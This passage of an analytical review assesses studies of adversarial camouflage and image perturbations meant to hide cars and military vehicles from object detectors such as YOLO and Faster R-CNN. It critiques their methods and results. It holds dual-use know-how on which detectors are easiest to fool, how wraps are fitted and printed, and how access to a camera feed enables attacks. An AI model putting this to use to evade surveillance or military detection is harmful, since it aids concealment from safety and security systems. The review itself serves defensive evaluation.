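Every figure matches a whole number of frames out of 88, so the sample size is probably 88 and 1.1% would be a single frame. The comparison with FCA is a little unfair. Liu and colleagues had to cut FCA's texture out of printed pictures of the car, and they applied it only to the areas that PAV-Camou covers, although FCA was designed for the whole body.

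The last two rows show how easily a texture can lose its effect. Without the rearranged map, the printed pattern had distortions that are hard to see, yet YOLOv3 detected the car in 79.5% of frames instead of 1.1%. It detected even the ordinary model less often than that, so something besides the camouflage, such as the lighting, may have changed between recordings.

Liu and colleagues also tested five defences on Faster R-CNN, using only rendered images. Adversarial training worked best, but it lowered the attack's success rate only from 89.8% to 75.6%. They cite a 2014 paper on bounded global noise for the training method but don't explain how they applied it. They also don't report re-optimising the texture against the hardened detector. This is a rare test of an adversarially trained detector against vehicle camouflage, but the training doesn't appear to have used patches.

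### What a small model leaves out

Detectors learn from photographs of real cars and often fail to recognise a scale model, even in ordinary paint. *Does Adversarial Camouflage Really Work on Real Objects?* (Di, Cai and colleagues, 2026) reports that, with both cars in ordinary paint, YOLOv5 missed the scale model in 31.56% of cases and the full-size car in 3.87%. RT-DETR, a transformer-based detector, missed the scale model in 32.78% of cases and never missed the full-size car.

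A smaller drop in confidence is enough to hide a vehicle when the detector is already unsure of it. In one of Di and colleagues' photographs of the full-size car, camouflage lowered the detector's confidence from 0.90 to 0.74, which is still a clear detection. The same drop of 0.16 would hide a scale model that started at 0.60 if the threshold were 0.5. This may partly explain why ACTIVE and CNCA did better on scale models than in simulation.

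Photographs of a scale model also differ from photographs of a real car. A camera must be 50 centimetres from a 1:20 model, or about 16 centimetres from a 1:64 one, to reproduce the perspective of a real car seen from 10 metres. Part of the model may be out of focus at such short range. Paving stones or a tabletop also look far too large beside the model, and the photographs don't show the haze and blur that affect images of a real vehicle hundreds of metres away.

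The pattern is also easier to fit to a scale model. A full-size car has door gaps, handles and trim, and the film has to stretch over large curved panels. PAV-Camou's results suggest that small errors of fit can matter a great deal.

### Wrapping a Peugeot 307

Di and colleagues covered a Peugeot 307 saloon in adversarial camouflage and photographed it outdoors. They describe this as the first quantitative test of full-coverage adversarial camouflage on a real vehicle. Earlier tests on real cars had mostly used stickers or strips.

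The texture came from an earlier project, which had optimised it against YOLOv3 for a different car and printed it for a model at about 1:24 scale. To fit it to the Peugeot, Di and colleagues matched the Peugeot's bonnet, doors, roof and boot to those of the earlier car. They moved, turned and rescaled the pattern for each part, then blended the joins. They used a neural network to enlarge the result and fill in plausible fine detail, and printed it on matt PVC film to reduce glare. Making and fitting the film took about a week, so the photographs of the ordinary car and the wrapped car were taken on different days.

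They pointed the car north, south, east and west in turn, photographed it all the way round from two distances, and added views from a rooftop about two storeys up. This produced 394 photographs, including some from before the wrapping. They then ran six detectors trained on COCO, with a confidence threshold of 0.25:

| Detector | AP50, ordinary | AP50, wrapped | Miss rate, ordinary | Miss rate, wrapped |
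|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | 98.8% | 94.1% | 3.87% | 17.00% |
| YOLOv8 | 98.7% | 95.9% | 4.66% | 10.50% |
| YOLO11 | 99.0% | 97.2% | 4.39% | 7.35% |
| RT-DETR | 99.5% | 98.4% | 0% | 2.50% |
| SSD | 99.5% | 98.5% | 14.10% | 12.70% |
| Faster R-CNN | 97.4% | 92.0% | 13.60% | 10.40% |

The camouflage hid the car from YOLOv5 in about one photograph in six. The newer YOLO models and RT-DETR were harder to fool, and SSD and Faster R-CNN missed the wrapped car slightly less often than the ordinary one. AP50, which doesn't depend on the confidence threshold, dropped for all six detectors but stayed above 90%.

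Some of these differences are small enough to be chance. The paper doesn't report how many of the 394 photographs show the wrapped car. If about half do, YOLOv5 missed the car roughly 8 times without the wrap and 33 times with it, which is unlikely to be chance. YOLO11's increase from about 9 misses to 14 could easily be chance. A detector also tends to give similar results on photographs taken a few steps apart, so the uncertainty is larger than it would be if the photographs were independent. On AP averaged over overlap thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95, YOLOv8 and RT-DETR scored slightly higher with the wrap than without it.

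When the attack worked, the detectors either found nothing or reported another object, such as a vase, a skateboard or a suitcase. Sometimes they reported a related vehicle class, which Di and colleagues attribute to the uncovered windows, wheels and headlights.

For three of the detectors, they also give miss rates in simulation and on a scale model. The first figure in each pair is for the ordinary car:

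| Test | YOLOv5 | YOLOv8 | RT-DETR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 28.78% → 59.50% | 29.20% → 63.20% | 13.09% → 63.27% |
| Scale model | 31.56% → 19.84% | 39.66% → 47.29% | 32.78% → 62.78% |
| Peugeot 307 | 3.87% → 17.00% | 4.66% → 10.50% | 0% → 2.50% |

The ordinary car was much easier to detect outdoors than in simulation, so it helps to compare relative drops in detection rate. With the camouflage, YOLOv5's rate fell from 71.2% to 40.5% in simulation, a relative drop of 43%. On the Peugeot, it fell from 96.1% to 83.0%, a relative drop of about 14%. For RT-DETR, the relative drop was 58% in simulation and 2.5% on the Peugeot.

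Di and colleagues describe the scale-model results as intermediate. That description fits RT-DETR but not YOLOv5, which missed the camouflaged scale model less often than the ordinary one. The camouflage still disrupted YOLOv5, mostly by causing false detections, which cut its precision on the scale model from 97.4% to 45.1%.

### Dusk and drone photographs

Di and colleagues took another 200 photographs of the wrapped car between late afternoon and dusk. YOLOv5 missed it in 7.6% of cases, less than half its daytime rate. Faster R-CNN missed it in 0.5%, and SSD never missed it. The researchers suggest that a camera captures less of the pattern's fine detail in low light, so the detectors rely more on the car's outline, wheels and windows.

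This is plausible, but they report no photographs of the ordinary car at dusk. Faster R-CNN and SSD also detected the wrapped car at dusk more reliably than the ordinary car by day, which they missed at rates of 13.60% and 14.10%. The camouflage can't explain that improvement, so the photographs must differ in some other way that changes miss rates by 13 or 14 points, about as much as the wrap's whole effect on YOLOv5. Since the ordinary and wrapped cars were also photographed on different days, the 13-point rise for YOLOv5 is only a rough estimate of the camouflage's effect.

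A small drone then took 26 photographs from above. YOLOv5 labelled the car a snowboard, Faster R-CNN a bottle, and both YOLOv9 and DETR a mobile phone. Di and colleagues conclude that the camouflage works especially well from overhead, where the patterned roof fills much of the view and the wheels are hidden. They give examples of these mistakes but no miss rate, and they report no drone photographs of the ordinary car.

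The missing comparison matters because detectors often misread ordinary cars from above. Liu and colleagues found that detection of an ordinary car in simulated images fell rapidly once the camera was more than 45 degrees up. From the top, the detector always labelled the car a mobile phone, with a confidence above 0.9. At least some of the labels in the drone photographs might therefore have been the same without camouflage.

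### Weak camouflage or a poor copy?

The Peugeot result could mean that full-body camouflage works much less well on real cars than in simulations, or that Di and colleagues tested a damaged copy of a texture that would otherwise have worked. They give weight to both explanations, blaming the enlargement, printing, natural light and the changes made to fit the texture to a new car, but also suggesting that detectors trained on a dataset as large and varied as COCO may already be fairly robust.

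PAV-Camou's results make a poor copy quite likely. Distortions barely visible on a model raised YOLOv3's detection rate from 1.1% to 79.5%, so cutting up a texture, rescaling the pieces and inventing fine detail could do similar harm. Di and colleagues could have checked this by rendering the finished design on a digital Peugeot 307, but they report no such test. It would have helped show whether the redesign weakened the camouflage or whether printing or outdoor conditions did.

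Moving a pattern to another car doesn't always weaken it so much. Suryanto and colleagues optimised ACTIVE on five other cars, but the pattern still worked on the 1:10 model of a Tesla Model 3. ACTIVE's repeating pattern is designed for use on different vehicles, whereas Di and colleagues had to adapt a texture made for one car.

The original texture also wasn't especially strong. In simulation, YOLOv5 still detected 40.5% of the camouflaged cars, whereas the best attacks from 2024 and 2025 reduce AP50 to a few per cent on the detectors they target. The Peugeot test doesn't include YOLOv3, the detector the texture was made to fool, so all six results come from transfer attacks and provide little evidence about an attacker who knows the detector. Transfer can't explain the gap between simulation and the road, because the simulated results for YOLOv5, YOLOv8 and RT-DETR came from transfer attacks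 too.

Physical attacks on full-size cars can be much more effective. *Infrared Adversarial Car Stickers* (Zhu, 2024) describes tests on two real Mercedes-Benz A200Ls with stickers of aluminium film 0.08 millimetres thick. The film changes how much heat the surface gives off, and so how the car looks to an infrared camera. The attack succeeded against Faster R-CNN 91.49% of the time across various angles, distances and scenes. This shows that an adversarial pattern can work on a full-size car despite its gaps and curves, but a printed colour pattern might not do as well, because an infrared camera records heat rather than colour.

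Di and colleagues most likely tested a poor copy of a moderately strong camouflage, in photographs where the car was easy to see. The result is good evidence that an attacker can't just enlarge a published texture and expect it to hide a car from a detector, but much weaker evidence about a texture made for the car and detector being attacked.

This wrap would also be a poor test of a defence, because the undefended detectors still found the wrapped Peugeot in 83% to 97.5% of cases.

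### Can a digital test stand in for a physical one?

Li and colleagues tested PBCAT mainly on rendered clothing. They argue that a defence that works digitally will work better outdoors, because an attack loses some of its strength when it is made into a physical object. If this is right, defenders can do most of their testing on a computer and treat the results as a worst case.

The argument has a simple mathematical form. Let $L_{sim}(f,T)$ be the average loss of detector $f$ on texture $T$ in simulation, and $L_{road}(f,T)$ its average loss when someone prints the texture and puts it on a real object. Then

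$$L_{road}(f,T)\le L_{sim}(f,T)\ \text{ for every } T \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \max_T L_{road}(f,T)\;\le\;\max_T L_{sim}(f,T)$$

If no texture does more harm on the road than in simulation, the harm done by the worst texture in simulation is an upper limit for the road.

The Peugeot test supports the premise. All three detectors with simulated results found the wrapped car much more easily on the road than in the simulator. They also found the ordinary car more easily on the road, so part of the difference is unrelated to camouflage. The comparison might reverse for a distant, half-hidden car in the rain.

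In contrast, ACTIVE and CNCA both degraded YOLOv3's detection more on scale models than in simulation. This may be because detectors have difficulty with model cars, in which case we can infer little about real cars from these results. Even so, they are reason enough not to assume that the premise always holds.

Even if the premise is true, a digital test with a crude renderer may miss the worst texture, as Zhou and colleagues' experiments with RAUCA suggest. The simulated textures also have to include whatever the attacker might use on the road. For example, a colour simulator can't represent Zhu's aluminium film.

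Adversarial training itself might also reduce a detector's accuracy outdoors. After their clothing tests, Zhang, Hu and colleagues suspected that it makes small objects harder to find. If so, a hardened detector could do well on large, clear rendered objects and worse on small ones in real footage.

So the argument gives some reason to trust a defence that does well against strong, freshly optimised digital attacks, as full PBCAT did against the clothing textures in its tests. But a detector that fails digital tests may still find most painted cars on the road, because the paint job is imperfect. A vehicle detector as weak in digital tests as PBCAT's patch-only version might therefore do well against a wrap like the one on the Peugeot. That protection would come from the attacker's mistakes and would shrink as attackers got better at printing and fitting wraps.

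### Tests on military vehicles

Public physical tests on military vehicles are even scarcer. *Adversarial artificial intelligence*, a technical note by Yu and Chopra for the US Army's Engineer Research and Development Center, describes an "initial foray" into how changes to a vehicle's appearance affect a neural network. They used a smartphone to photograph 1:35 plastic models of the M2 Bradley infantry fighting vehicle, which is about 19 centimetres long at that scale, and the M1064 mortar carrier. The work produced training and test images, trained networks and mocked-up adversarial examples. It shows that army engineers took the problem seriously, but it did not test hardened detectors, and the doubts about toy cars also apply to these models.

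*Adversarial AI image perturbation attack invariant to object scale and type*, a 2024 TNO study by van Lier, den Hollander and Kuijf, uses recordings of nine real vehicles, including a T-72 tank, several armoured carriers, a pickup truck and an SUV. Each vehicle drives in a circle 100 metres across. The recordings cover distances from 1,000 to 5,000 metres, but the experiments use only those up to 4,500. Den Hollander also worked on the 2020 study of aircraft patches.

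The attack in this study alters the digital image, not the vehicle. It adds one faint pattern of bounded global noise to the whole image, changing each pixel by at most 8 steps out of 255. An attacker would need access to the camera or its video stream, for instance through a cyberattack or during maintenance. Van Lier and colleagues trained YOLOv3 on the recordings and then optimised the pattern against it with full access to the model.

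Within one type of image, the patterns worked well at distances and on vehicles they were not optimised for. In daytime infrared, a pattern optimised only on vehicles at 1,500 metres lowered mean mAP at the other distances from 0.55 to 0.07. Shuffling the pattern's pixels weakened the effect, lowering mean mAP only to 0.46, and random noise left it at 0.55. A pattern optimised on only two vehicles, an infantry fighting vehicle and the SUV, lowered mAP on the other seven from 0.62 to 0.02.

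The patterns worked much less well on types of image they weren't made for. The daytime infrared pattern lowered mAP by 39% on night-time infrared and 29% on visible light, and a pattern made for visible light lowered it by only 7% and 2% on the two kinds of infrared. Each type of image had its own trained detector, so these tests changed both the images and the network and can't show how much of the weaker effect came from the camera.

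For painted vehicles, the most useful figures are those measured without an attack. YOLOv3's mAP on daytime infrared fell from 0.86 at 1,000 metres to 0.10 at 4,500 metres. At the longest range, the detector already missed so much that camouflage could hardly make it worse, and any gain from adversarial training would be difficult to measure. By contrast, the detectors found the ordinary car in the Peugeot photographs so easily that a moderate loss of confidence rarely hid it. A test of camouflage or a defence is most informative at ranges between these extremes.

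For many real attackers, the hardest part may come before they print anything. In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues (2022) examined attacks that hide objects from US military AI systems. They found many infeasible in practice because they required too much knowledge of the system and an impractical way of delivering the attack. The Peugeot test illustrates part of this difficulty, since its texture was made for another car and another detector. However, a military would make attacks considerably easier if it released its detector's weights or built on a public model without changing it much.
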